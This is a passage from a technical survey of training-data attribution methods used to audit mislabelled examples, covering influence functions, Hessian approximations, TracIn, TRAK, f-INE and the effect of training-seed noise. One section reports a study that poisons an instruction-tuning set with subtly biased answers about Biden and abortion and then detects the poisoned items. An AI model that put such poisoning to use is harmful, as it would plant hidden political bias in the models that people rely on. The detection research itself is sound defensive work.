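Leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so they are small on average when there are many points and few coefficients. But neural networks often have more parameters than examples. In a regression with as many coefficients as points, the curve passes through every point, so all the residuals are 0 and all the leverages are 1. The influence function then predicts no shift anywhere, even if one value is badly wrong. Similarly, when a network has completely fitted a wrong label, its loss and gradient on that example are close to zero.

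### Damping and inverting the Hessian

The formula only works if the loss curves upwards in every direction. A neural network's loss is flat in many directions, and it may curve downwards in some if training stopped before reaching a minimum. Koh and Liang therefore add a small number λ to the curvature in every direction, a step called *damping*. With λ = 0.001, a direction with a curvature of 1 keeps almost all of its contribution to the self-influence, but one with a curvature of 0.0001 loses about 90%.

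Many later implementations also replace H with the *Gauss–Newton matrix* G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. For standard losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI is invertible for any λ > 0, where I is the identity matrix.

Size is the other obstacle. ResNet50 has 25.5 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 650 trillion entries, which would take up 2.6 petabytes at four bytes each. Fortunately, a program can multiply the Hessian by a vector without ever writing the Hessian out, at a cost similar to computing a gradient. Koh and Liang used this trick in an algorithm called LiSSA, which builds up the inverse from a series. For a single direction with curvature c, the series is

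1/c = 1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + (1 − c)³ + …

If c is 0.5, four terms give 1.875, close to the true value of 2, but if c is 0.01, a hundred terms give only 63, when the true value is 100. Flat directions can therefore take thousands of steps, and stopping early has much the same effect as extra damping.

LiSSA saves time by estimating the curvature from a few random examples at each step. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, attribute much of the inconsistency in influence estimates to this sampling. By choosing more representative examples, they matched the best result of random sampling with up to 30% less computing time and about 40% less memory. They tested this by making a network forget a whole class of images, so the results don't show how much individual scores improve.

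Auditing 50,000 training examples with LiSSA takes 50,000 runs, because self-influence needs a new H⁻¹g for each example. Finding the training examples that affect one test image takes only one run, since the H⁻¹g for that image can be reused with every training example.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead builds an approximate inverse that works for every example:

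1. It ignores interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block of the matrix.
2. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the slopes at its outputs. EK-FAC treats these as independent and summarises each in a small matrix.
3. It combines the main directions (eigenvectors) of the two small matrices and measures the curvature along each combined direction.

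For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, but the two small matrices together have only 2 million. This makes EK-FAC practical even for the language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The drawback is that its error is fixed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that LiSSA gets closer to the right answer with more steps, whereas EK-FAC has no further steps to take.

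### Koh and Liang's spam experiment

Koh and Liang gave an early demonstration of self-influence as an auditing tool. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails from a spam dataset called Enron1. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the words in each email, and simulated an auditor who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects any flipped labels. They compared this ordering with two baselines, ordering by training loss and random order.

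Across 40 repeats with different flipped labels, checking by self-influence found more of the flipped labels than either baseline for the same number of checks. It also restored accuracy on 1,035 test emails sooner.

The comparison with training loss is more informative. In logistic regression, self-influence is (1 − p)² times a leverage term, where p is the probability the model gives to the email's label. Training loss depends only on p, so the result suggests that leverage helps find errors. However, the test favoured self-influence, because logistic regression satisfies the assumptions of the derivation and random flips are easier to find than mistakes that follow a pattern.

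Koh and Liang also compared their estimates with actual retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression on MNIST. For a convolutional network that had only 2,616 parameters and had not fully converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 training images with the most influence on one test image.

### The claim that influence functions are fragile

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They removed one training image, continued training the finished model briefly, and compared the change in a test image's loss with the estimate. The table gives the rank correlations over the 40 most influential training images, for the test image with the highest loss.

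| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The results also depended on the test image. The correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09 for an image with a median loss. On ImageNet, both images that Basu and colleagues tried gave correlations below 0.15.

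A poor approximation of the inverse can't explain all of this. Basu and colleagues could compute the Hessian exactly on Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements, but the correlation was still only 0.51 for a small network. It rose to 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

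The retraining results may be unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more epochs without removing any data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. They note that such changes can outweigh the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments and attributed part of the apparent fragility to how researchers check the estimates.

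Another limitation for an audit is that the experiments measure a training image's effect on the prediction for a test image, and this effect is usually tiny. An audit measures a training image's effect on the prediction for that same image, which was much easier to reproduce in Feldman and Zhang's retraining experiments.

### The reply that they answer a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that the estimates often disagree with retraining, but deny that this makes them wrong. They divide the disagreement into five parts:

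- **Starting point.** Retraining normally starts from random parameters, while an influence function describes a small move away from the finished model.
- **Damping.** The extra term λ keeps the estimate close to the finished model, and retraining has no such restriction.
- **Early stopping.** If training stopped early, further training without z also improves the model in ways that have nothing to do with z.
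- **Linearisation.** The formula extends a straight line where the true response may curve.
- **Solver error.** Algorithms such as LiSSA compute the inverse only approximately.

They measured each part on models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. In the neural networks, the starting point, damping and early stopping caused most of the disagreement. Linearisation and solver error usually contributed much less.

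Bae and colleagues then defined a target that an influence function does estimate well, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

average change in the model's predictions − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × squared distance from the finished model's parameters

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training set, measured by a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance derived from the loss. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their previous values.

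In one experiment, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random MNIST images one at a time. They compared the influence function's estimates with three versions of the true answer:

| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | With retraining from the finished model | With the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
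| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty removals are too few for precise correlations, but the contrast is clear.

Later work has mostly adopted this interpretation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes estimates based on G + λI as the exact influence for the PBRF, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks its estimates against the PBRF instead of against retraining.

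However, the PBRF can differ sharply from a memorisation score when the model has fitted a wrong label. The first term penalises changes to the finished model's predictions, including its prediction for z. If the model gives the wrong label a probability near 1, the gradient is close to zero, so the PBRF hardly moves. A model retrained from scratch without z might never predict that label.

Bae and colleagues argue that auditors can find mislabelled examples without knowing exactly how retraining would change the model. That is reasonable if the auditor only needs a ranking, since mislabelled examples may still have larger gradients than correctly labelled ones. But a self-influence estimate measures a different quantity from a memorisation score, so memorisation thresholds such as 0.5 don't apply to it.

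### What better Hessian approximations changed

Recent studies have returned to checking influence scores against retraining, but in a way that is less sensitive to chance. Researchers retrain several times on each of many random halves of the data and average the results for each half. They then predict each half's average by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it. The rank correlation between the predictions and the averages is the *linear datamodelling score*.

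*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) used this score to test whether a more accurate Hessian gives better influence estimates. The researchers trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 retraining runs per setting. More accurate approximations consistently did better. The exact Hessian was roughly level with or slightly ahead of the full Gauss–Newton matrix. Next came the Gauss–Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, and finally K-FAC, an older version of EK-FAC that doesn't measure the curvature along each combined direction. The differences were smaller when networks were closer to convergence and larger when networks were deeper.

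Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found large gains on bigger models. Their algorithm, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it with steps similar to LiSSA's, usually fewer than 200, where LiSSA may need thousands. It scored around 0.5 in many settings. Averaging over several models gave a score of 0.6 for ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues also found that the flat directions, which damping and early stopping suppress, matter a great deal for accuracy.

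Part of the poor reputation of influence functions therefore came from inaccurate inverses. With a better inverse, influence functions predict the average result of retraining moderately well, even in deep networks. These scores are not directly comparable with Basu and colleagues' correlations, though, because leaving out half the data has a much larger effect than leaving out one image.

The extra accuracy takes a lot of compute in an audit because ASTRA has to run separately for each example. At 200 steps each, 50,000 examples take 10 million steps, about as many as 160 full training runs of 160 epochs with a batch size of 128. Scoring every example with EK-FAC and then using ASTRA only for the highest-scoring ones takes less compute.

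*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) samples many sets of parameters near those of the trained model and measures how the losses on different examples vary together, which avoids inverting the Hessian. The method was as accurate as the best classical influence functions, and the computation it needed grew more slowly with model size.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which also avoids the Hessian. TracIn adds up what an example contributed during training instead of estimating the effect of removing it.

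1. Suppose that training uses one example at a time. Each time it uses z, record how much the loss on another example z′ falls. The total is the influence of z on z′. Summed over all training examples, these influences equal the whole fall in the loss on z′ during training.
2. A step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η times the gradient of z's loss. If the step is small, the loss on z′ falls by about η g(z)·g(z′), where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. On MNIST, this approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes.
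3. Real training uses batches of b examples, so each example gets 1/b of its product.
4. Replaying every step is impractical. TracIn uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training, and assumes that each example came up once between one checkpoint and the next.

The result, with g_k for a gradient at checkpoint k, is

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ over checkpoints k of η_k g_k(z)·g_k(z′)

For self-influence, z′ is z, and the product is the squared length of its own gradient.

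The checkpoints matter because a fitted label leaves almost no gradient at the end of training. Here are some invented figures with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Training example | Gradient length early | Midway | At the end | Score from all three | Score from the end only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear truck, labelled "truck" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| Cat, labelled "chair" | 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.30 | 0.00004 |

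Pruthi and colleagues warn that using only the final model can give noisy results. They recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and advise against those from the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates. The errors found also depend on the checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, the top of the list had more mislabelled deer and frogs at epoch 30, and more mislabelled trucks at epoch 150.

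TracIn handles duplicates better than leave-one-out does. Two copies of a mislabelled photograph both have large gradients while the network is learning them, so both can get high scores. But TracIn does not account for whether other examples support a label. An ordinary photograph may have a large gradient early in training, even if the network would have predicted its label correctly without training on it.

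The scores also depend on how the model is parameterised. In the five-point regression, the squared gradients at x = 0 and x = 2 are 0.64 and 3.2 on the final line. Measuring x from 2 instead of 0 swaps these two values, even though the line is the same. An influence function doesn't change, because the inverse Hessian compensates for the shift.

The 2022 survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out that TracIn's original definition assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which is unrealistic. The checkpoint formula is therefore a heuristic for most modern networks.

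To save time, Pruthi and colleagues often used only the gradients of the last layer. These are the errors in the predicted class probabilities multiplied by the layer's input representation, so computing them doesn't require backpropagating through the earlier layers.

### TRAK and kernel-based leave-one-out

*TRAK* (2023) approximates the network as a regression by treating its output as linear in the parameters near their trained values. Each example's gradient then serves as its input variables. Random projections compress each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand. TRAK then applies a leave-one-out approximation for logistic regression and averages the scores over several trained models. As in the five-point example, self-influence is roughly leverage times residual. The method requires a differentiable model, and its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation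 fits.

In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) don't use a trained network. They define leave-one-out distinguishability as the statistical distance between the predictions of models trained with and without an example. If the distance compares only the average chance of predicting the example's own label, it is the memorisation score. Other distances also reflect changes in how much predictions vary between runs.

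To compute it, Ye and colleagues replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the outputs of an untrained network of the same design as its layers become infinitely wide. A *kernel* gives the similarity of any two inputs. Write K for the table of similarities between training examples, y for the labels as numbers, and C for K + σ²I, where σ² is the assumed noise in the labels. A standard identity then gives every leave-one-out residual from a single inverse:

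leave-one-out residual of i = (C⁻¹y)_i / (C⁻¹)_ii

This is the counterpart of e/(1 − h) in linear regression, so high-leverage examples cause no extra error. Ye and colleagues compared the averages with leave-one-out retraining of real networks and found that their method correlated more strongly with retraining than influence functions or TracIn did. It took 40 minutes on a GPU, while retraining took 100 hours.

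The comparison used fully connected networks, which are simpler than most image classifiers. The kernel also stays fixed, so the method can't show what a real network memorises by changing its representation of the data.

### What each method needs

The table compares the requirements for computing the self-influence of all n examples.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Extra memory | Computing time |
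|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampled retraining | Data and training code | Very little | About 500 to 4,000 training runs |
| Influence function with LiSSA | Final model | A few times the size of the model | One LiSSA run per example, often with thousands of steps |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final model | A few times the size of the model | A few passes over the data to fit the matrices, then one gradient per example |
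| Influence function with ASTRA | Final model | As for EK-FAC | As for EK-FAC, plus up to a few hundred steps per example |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their learning rates | The saved checkpoints | One gradient per example and checkpoint |
| TRAK | One or more final models | Compressed gradients (0.8 GB for 50,000 examples at 4,096 numbers each) | One gradient per example and model, then one small inverse |
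| Kernel-based leave-one-out | Data and a kernel for the network's design | An n × n table (20 GB for 50,000 examples) | One inverse, which takes about n³ operations |

The plain kernel method needs too much memory for large datasets. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, its table would take about 13 terabytes. EK-FAC and TRAK suit an auditor who has only a finished model. TracIn is the simplest to program, but it needs checkpoints from the middle of training, so anyone planning to use it should save several while the loss is still falling.

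## Checking that a score is not training randomness

An auditor who trains a model twice on the same data gets two different models, and usually two different lists of suspicious examples. A score is useful only if it depends more on the example than on the training run.

### Why two runs on the same data differ

A training program makes its random choices using a random number generator that starts from a number called the *seed*. The seed normally determines the starting parameters, the order of the examples and any random changes to the inputs (data augmentation), such as flipping a photograph.

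*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measures these three sources separately. When all three varied, test accuracy after one epoch had a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points between runs. Varying only one source lowered the variance by just 25–40%. Any one source alone therefore produces most of the variance, whereas each would account for about a third on average if their effects were additive.

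*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) attributes the variation between training runs to instability, meaning that a small change in the starting parameters grows into a large change in the final ones. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences can make models differ as much as new starting parameters do. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on a GPU diverged within 100 steps with everything else held constant, and only runs on a CPU gave identical predictions.

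Fixing the seed doesn't remove training randomness from a leave-one-out score. In most training programs, deleting one example shifts every later example in the training order, so the two runs differ in much more than the missing example.

Fine-tuning an existing language model involves less randomness, but still some. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeats one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and finds that the variation between runs is roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report for a benchmark score.

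### How many runs an effect needs

Suppose the loss on an example has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and removing a training example changes its average by δ. An auditor trains R models with the example and R without it, then subtracts one average from the other. The standard error of this difference is σ√(2/R). For the effect to be twice its standard error, the auditor needs

R = 8 × (σ/δ)²

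| Size of the effect, compared with the standard deviation between runs | Runs with the example, and again without it |
|---|---|
| Equal | 8 |
| Half | 32 |
| A tenth | 800 |
| A hundredth | 80,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. Pairing the runs can reduce this number. If each run without the example shares its seed with a run that includes it, and the paired results have a correlation of r, the number of runs needed is the figure in the table multiplied by 1 − r.

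Large memorisation scores are much easier to detect than small ones. If models always predict "chair" for a mislabelled cat when they train on that image, and never otherwise, a handful of runs is enough to show the effect. By the same standard, a blurred vehicle with a score of 0.5 needs about 4 runs with the image and 4 without it. A score of 0.1, from probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, needs about 200 of each.

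An audit also tests many examples at once. If 50,000 examples have no effect, over 1,100 of them will score more than two standard errors above zero by chance. Raising the threshold to four standard errors reduces that number to one or two, but detecting the same effect then takes four times as many runs.

### Evidence that averaging recovers the signal

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a single example has a detectable effect. They trained a small network to predict concrete strength from ingredients and age, then removed single examples and retrained many times, with new seeds each time. They compared the results with predictions from *unrolled differentiation*, which follows a training run step by step and calculates how giving an example less weight would change the final parameters.

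The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to 0 for single runs, because the outputs depended far more on the seed than on which example was removed. Averaging over seeds revealed the small differences between removals, and with hundreds of seeds the correlation approached 0.9. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Noisy retraining may also explain some of Basu and colleagues' low correlations. The test used a very small network and one fixed query, so it doesn't show how many seeds a large model would need.

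*LoRIF* includes a larger test, on the language model GPT2-small. The training set was 1,024 passages from Wikipedia articles, and the researchers picked 50 of these passages at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models on the set with one of the chosen passages removed, a different one each time, for 2,550 runs in total. They measured how removing each passage changed the loss on 487 other passages, then averaged the changes over the 50 seeds.

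To keep paired runs alike, the researchers switched off dropout (a technique that randomly disables units during training), used deterministic GPU operations, and deleted the chosen passage from its batch without moving any other passage. That batch had seven passages instead of eight, and the other batches stayed the same.

The average rank correlation between LoRIF's scores and the measured effects was 0.397, compared with 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses gradients. The influence estimates therefore help predict the effects of single removals, but they are far from a perfect ranking. The 95% intervals of about ±0.012 cover only the choice of the 487 query passages, not the uncertainty from testing just 50 removals or the noise left after 50 seeds. Each training passage was about a thousandth of the training data, so its effect was probably larger than it would be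 in a full-sized dataset.

### Noise in the usual benchmark

The linear datamodelling score, the usual benchmark for influence estimates, relies on retraining with random halves of the data, so it is noisy too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the noise with 28,000 training runs on three tasks. They define λ as the variance between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. With R runs per subset, noise shrinks the correlation to

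observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The last three columns apply this formula to their measurements.

| Model and data | λ | Share of the true correlation left with 1 run per subset | With 5 runs | With 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text) | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| BERT on QNLI (matching questions to answers) | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | 100% |

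On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.6 would have a measured correlation of 0.29 with one run per subset, or 0.46 with the usual five. Training randomness shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so it makes them all look worse than they are without favouring any of them.

Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least twice on each subset. They estimate the noise from the disagreement between runs on the same subset, then subtract that estimate from the total variance before computing the correlation. With two runs per subset, they reproduced the usual five-run score just as accurately with 2–5 times fewer total runs. The correction gives a better estimate of how good a method is overall, but it doesn't reduce the noise in any single example's score.

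The CIFAR-10 ratio also roughly indicates how small one image's effect is. If the effects of training images add up, as the benchmark assumes, the variance from choosing a random half of 50,000 images is 12,500 times the variance of the individual effects. The standard deviation between runs is then √(3.43 × 12,500) ≈ 207 times the typical effect of one training image on the prediction for another. By the formula above, detecting that effect would take about 340,000 runs with the image and as many without it. An image's effect on its own prediction can be far larger, which is why auditing by memorisation score is feasible.

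### What an average leaves out

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that randomness should be part of the definition of influence. Training on a dataset gives a distribution of possible models, and removing an example changes that distribution. The removal can shift the average output, and it can also make the outputs more or less spread out. The *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another, covers both changes.

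In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another hardly shifted it but made the predictions vary much more between runs. When random groups of training examples were ranked by their effect on the average and by their effect on the variance, the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST, about what chance would give.

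The average across training runs is enough for the memorisation score, because a model either predicts the label or doesn't, so a single probability describes the whole distribution. The full distribution matters for scores based on losses or gradients, where two examples can have the same average effect for different reasons.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a new justification for influence functions. They prove that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence-function formula as training converges, except in directions where the loss is flat. An auditor can therefore approximate a sample of the models that retraining without the example would produce by training several models on the full data and adding the estimated shift to each.

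### f-INE: influence as a hypothesis test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, define influence by how easily somebody could tell whether a model trained on an example. Suppose an observer sees one measurement from a trained model, such as its loss on a photograph, and must choose between two hypotheses:

- **Null hypothesis:** the model trained on the full dataset.
- **Alternative:** the model trained on the dataset without the example.

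The observer makes a type I error, with probability α, if they decide that the example was missing when it was there, and a type II error, with probability β, if they decide that it was there when it was missing. The *trade-off curve* gives the lowest possible β for each α. If the example has no effect, the observer can only guess, and β = 1 − α. If the two sets of measurements never overlap, both error probabilities can be zero.

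If the observer decides that the example was missing whenever the model fails to predict its label, then α is one minus the probability of predicting the label with the example, and β is the probability of predicting it without the example. The memorisation score is therefore 1 − α − β. For the cat labelled "chair", both errors are 0 and the score is 1.

Trade-off curves don't always rank examples clearly. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and removing the other raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs, so the average gain is the same. Someone who retrains once would rather remove the first, while someone who retrains many times and keeps the best model would rather remove the second. The two curves cross, so neither example is more influential at every error rate.

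To get a single number, Panda and colleagues compare the curve with that of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are a distance μ apart. For these,

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. If the observer sets both error rates equal, μ = 1 means errors of 31%, μ = 2 means 16%, and μ = 3.3 means 5%. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

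The justification comes from *differential privacy*, a theory that limits how much a published result can reveal about whether any one person's record was in the data. Training consists of many small updates, and Panda and colleagues show that when each update reveals only a little about the example, the trade-off curve for the whole run approaches the one for telling two bell curves apart. They also show that if k updates each have an influence of μ, the influence of the whole run is at most μ√k. For example, a hundred updates with an influence of 0.2 each would give at most 2.

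### Estimating μ from one run

Measuring μ directly would require hundreds of training runs with and without each example. f-INE instead collects measurements during training:

1. Train two models on the full dataset, starting from different random parameters.
2. After each epoch, draw a random batch of other examples and add the example under test. Multiply the gradient of each example in the batch by the gradient of the query, as in TracIn, and average the results. In a label audit, the query is the example itself.
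3. Draw another random batch without the example and compute the same average.
4. Compute the average from step 2 for the second model too, and subtract it from both results. This removes the trend that the two models share as their losses fall.
5. At the end of training, compare all the values with the example against all the values without it. For each possible threshold between them, count the two kinds of error and convert them to μ. The score is the μ of the largest size.

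The computing time grows with the number of examples, parameters and epochs in the same way as TracIn's. But the "single run" needs a second model, which adds computation.

### How well f-INE works

Panda and colleagues first showed how sensitive other methods are to the order of the data. They trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the positions of the first two images of the digit 1. An image got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Over several seeds, f-INE selected more consistent sets of examples than influence functions, TracIn or TRAK.

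f-INE's consistency didn't make it better than TracIn at finding wrong labels. Panda and colleagues mislabelled a random 20% of MNIST, ranked the images by self-influence and measured recall at different points in the ranking. f-INE was level with TracIn, ahead by 0.05% on average, and beat influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85%. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, f-INE was again level with TracIn, and beat TRAK by 10.21% and influence functions by 14.04%. The wrong labels in both tests were random flips rather than human errors.

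The advantage over gradient averaging was clearer on language-model data. Panda and colleagues took LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with example answers, and added 50 instructions whose answers were subtly negative about Joe Biden. They did the same for abortion. They then fine-tuned the open language model Llama-3.1-8B and saved 100 checkpoints in each of three runs. On multiple-choice questions, the poisoned data raised the number of negative answers by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion.

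LESS is a version of TracIn for language models that averages the similarity between gradients over checkpoints. For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking included over 60% of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random order. A reviewer reading the top 20% of f-INE's list would still see about seven instructions for every poisoned one. f-INE's scores also varied less between the three runs, with a standard deviation relative to the average score that was 64% lower than for LESS.

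### What the single-run shortcut assumes

The definition compares models trained with and without an example, but both of f-INE's models train on it. Only the batches in steps 2 and 3 differ. Once the models have fitted a wrong label, the example's gradient is small in both, and nothing shows what a model would have predicted without that example. Retraining only the last layer failed for a similar reason. f-INE provides more information because it takes measurements throughout training, but TracIn also measures throughout training, which may explain why the two found wrong labels equally well.

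The test also treats the values from different epochs as independent samples. Each checkpoint starts from the previous one, so neighbouring values are likely to be similar, and 100 checkpoints hold less information than 100 separate runs. Subtracting the second model's values removes a shared trend, but not every dependence within a run. An auditor still has to repeat the run with another seed to find out how the result would differ.

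The bell-curve result requires many updates that each have a small effect, which may not hold for an example that the model learns in a few large steps. If the result held exactly, every threshold would give the same μ, and there would be no reason to take the largest. In practice, the largest μ often comes from extreme thresholds, where the estimate depends on very few checkpoints. If 1 of 100 values with the example and 3 of 100 without it exceed a threshold, the formula gives a μ of 0.45, although this difference can easily arise by chance. Taking the largest of many such estimates makes examples with no influence look influential.

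One of Panda and colleagues' cases depends on such extremes. f-INE scored a subtly biased story about Biden's childhood at 2.64, while LESS had scored it at only 0.04. The averages with and without the story were close, but only the values without it had a long tail. Panda and colleagues present this as a strength of comparing whole distributions. However, the two batches also contain different random examples, which may account for some of the tail.

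### Checks an auditor can run

The first check is to repeat the audit with new seeds, starting from training. Some methods also have randomness of their own, such as the random projections in TRAK, and it is tempting to repeat only that part because it takes less time. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) explains why this isn't enough, using methods that make a trained model forget some of its data. With I training seeds and J repeats of the later step for each, the variance of the average is

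training variance / I + later variance / (I × J)

Suppose training randomness accounts for 80% of a score's variance. Averaging 100 repeats on one trained model leaves 80.2% of the original variance, while averaging one repeat from each of five trained models leaves 20%.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) shows how a conclusion can change between seeds. The researchers tried to identify which of a language model's own practice answers had taught it a behaviour during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. They ran the experiment three times, changing only the seed. One score based on the direction of gradients was no better than chance for the first seed, but had an AUC of about 0.63 for the other two. When the researchers drew new answers from the model trained with the second seed, the score's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, no longer distinguishable from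 chance.

The second check is to compare the top of the lists, since a reviewer will read those examples. If the reviewer can read 2,500 of 50,000 examples, two unrelated lists of that length would share about 125 by chance, a Jaccard similarity of 0.03. If the two lists being compared share 2,000, the similarity is 0.67, and a fifth of the reviewer's list still depends on the seed.

Two sets of scores can correlate well over all examples and still rank different examples highest. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each of 75 features contributes to a model's behaviour, using different samples of 2,000 prompts. The full sets of weights were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same proportions), but the Jaccard similarity of the top five features ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. The prompts varied rather than the training, but lists of training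 examples can have the same problem.

If the lists disagree, the auditor can average the scores over seeds and begin the review with the examples that appear on every list. Averaging can also make the scores more accurate, as Wang and colleagues found with ASTRA.

Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a score measures the right thing. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compares attribution methods on models trained on tabular data. Rankings were fairly stable across seeds and checkpoints (0.85 for influence functions and 0.80 for TracIn), but two methods can each be stable and still disagree about which examples matter.

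An auditor can plant known errors to estimate the audit's recall, which is the share of label errors it finds. The auditor changes the labels of a small random sample, such as 500 of 50,000 examples, reruns the audit and counts how many of the 500 reach the part of the list that a reviewer would read. If 400 do, the estimated recall is 80%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 50 planted errors, the standard error would be about 6 points.

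The planted errors should stay the same while the training seed changes, as in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026). Any difference in recall then comes from training, not from some labels being easier to catch. Repeating the test with a different sample shows how much the choice of labels matters.

Random wrong labels are easier to find than likely confusions, such as trucks labelled as automobiles, so the auditor should plant both kinds and report recall separately for each. To estimate precision, a reviewer also has to check a sample of the other examples near the top of the ranking by hand, because some of them will have real errors that nobody has found yet. The auditor should restore the original labels before training the final model.

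## Cheaper scores read from one training run

A single training run already computes the loss on every example many times. *Training-dynamics scores* use these losses, or the predictions behind them, to rank the examples. They rely on the fact that networks tend to learn labels that agree with other examples first, and to fit wrong or isolated labels later.

### Why networks fit wrong labels late

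Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of cats, 990 labelled "cat" and 10 labelled "chair". Each training step moves the parameters by the average gradient of a batch. The 990 correctly labelled photographs push the network to predict "cat" from fur and whiskers, while the other ten push it to predict "chair" from the same features. The ten are outnumbered 99 to one, so the network first learns to predict "cat" for all 1,000.

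The usual loss for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label. With ten classes, p starts near 0.1 and the loss near 2.3. As the network learns to recognise cats, p might drop to 0.02 for mislabelled cats, which raises their loss to 3.9. Meanwhile, the loss on correctly labelled cats falls towards zero, so at this stage the loss separates right labels from wrong ones well.

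The balance then shifts, because each example pushes with a strength of roughly 1 − p. Once the network gives the correct cats a probability of 0.99, each pushes with a strength of 0.01, or about 10 in total. The ten mislabelled cats still push with a strength near 1 each, also about 10 in total. The network can now lower its loss by using details found only in the mislabelled images, such as an unusual background. After that, p is close to 1 for every example, and the loss no longer shows which labels are wrong.

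Atypical examples usually come in between. Few other examples help the network to learn them, but few push against them either.

Li and colleagues measured this change on the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels. After two epochs, the loss ranked wrong labels above right ones with an AUC of 0.980. After 40 epochs, when the network had fitted 99% of the wrong labels, the AUC was 0.757. Gradient length and self-influence, computed from the final model, did no better. The network had already trained on ImageNet, so it needed only two epochs to learn the main classes, fewer than a network that starts from random parameters needs.

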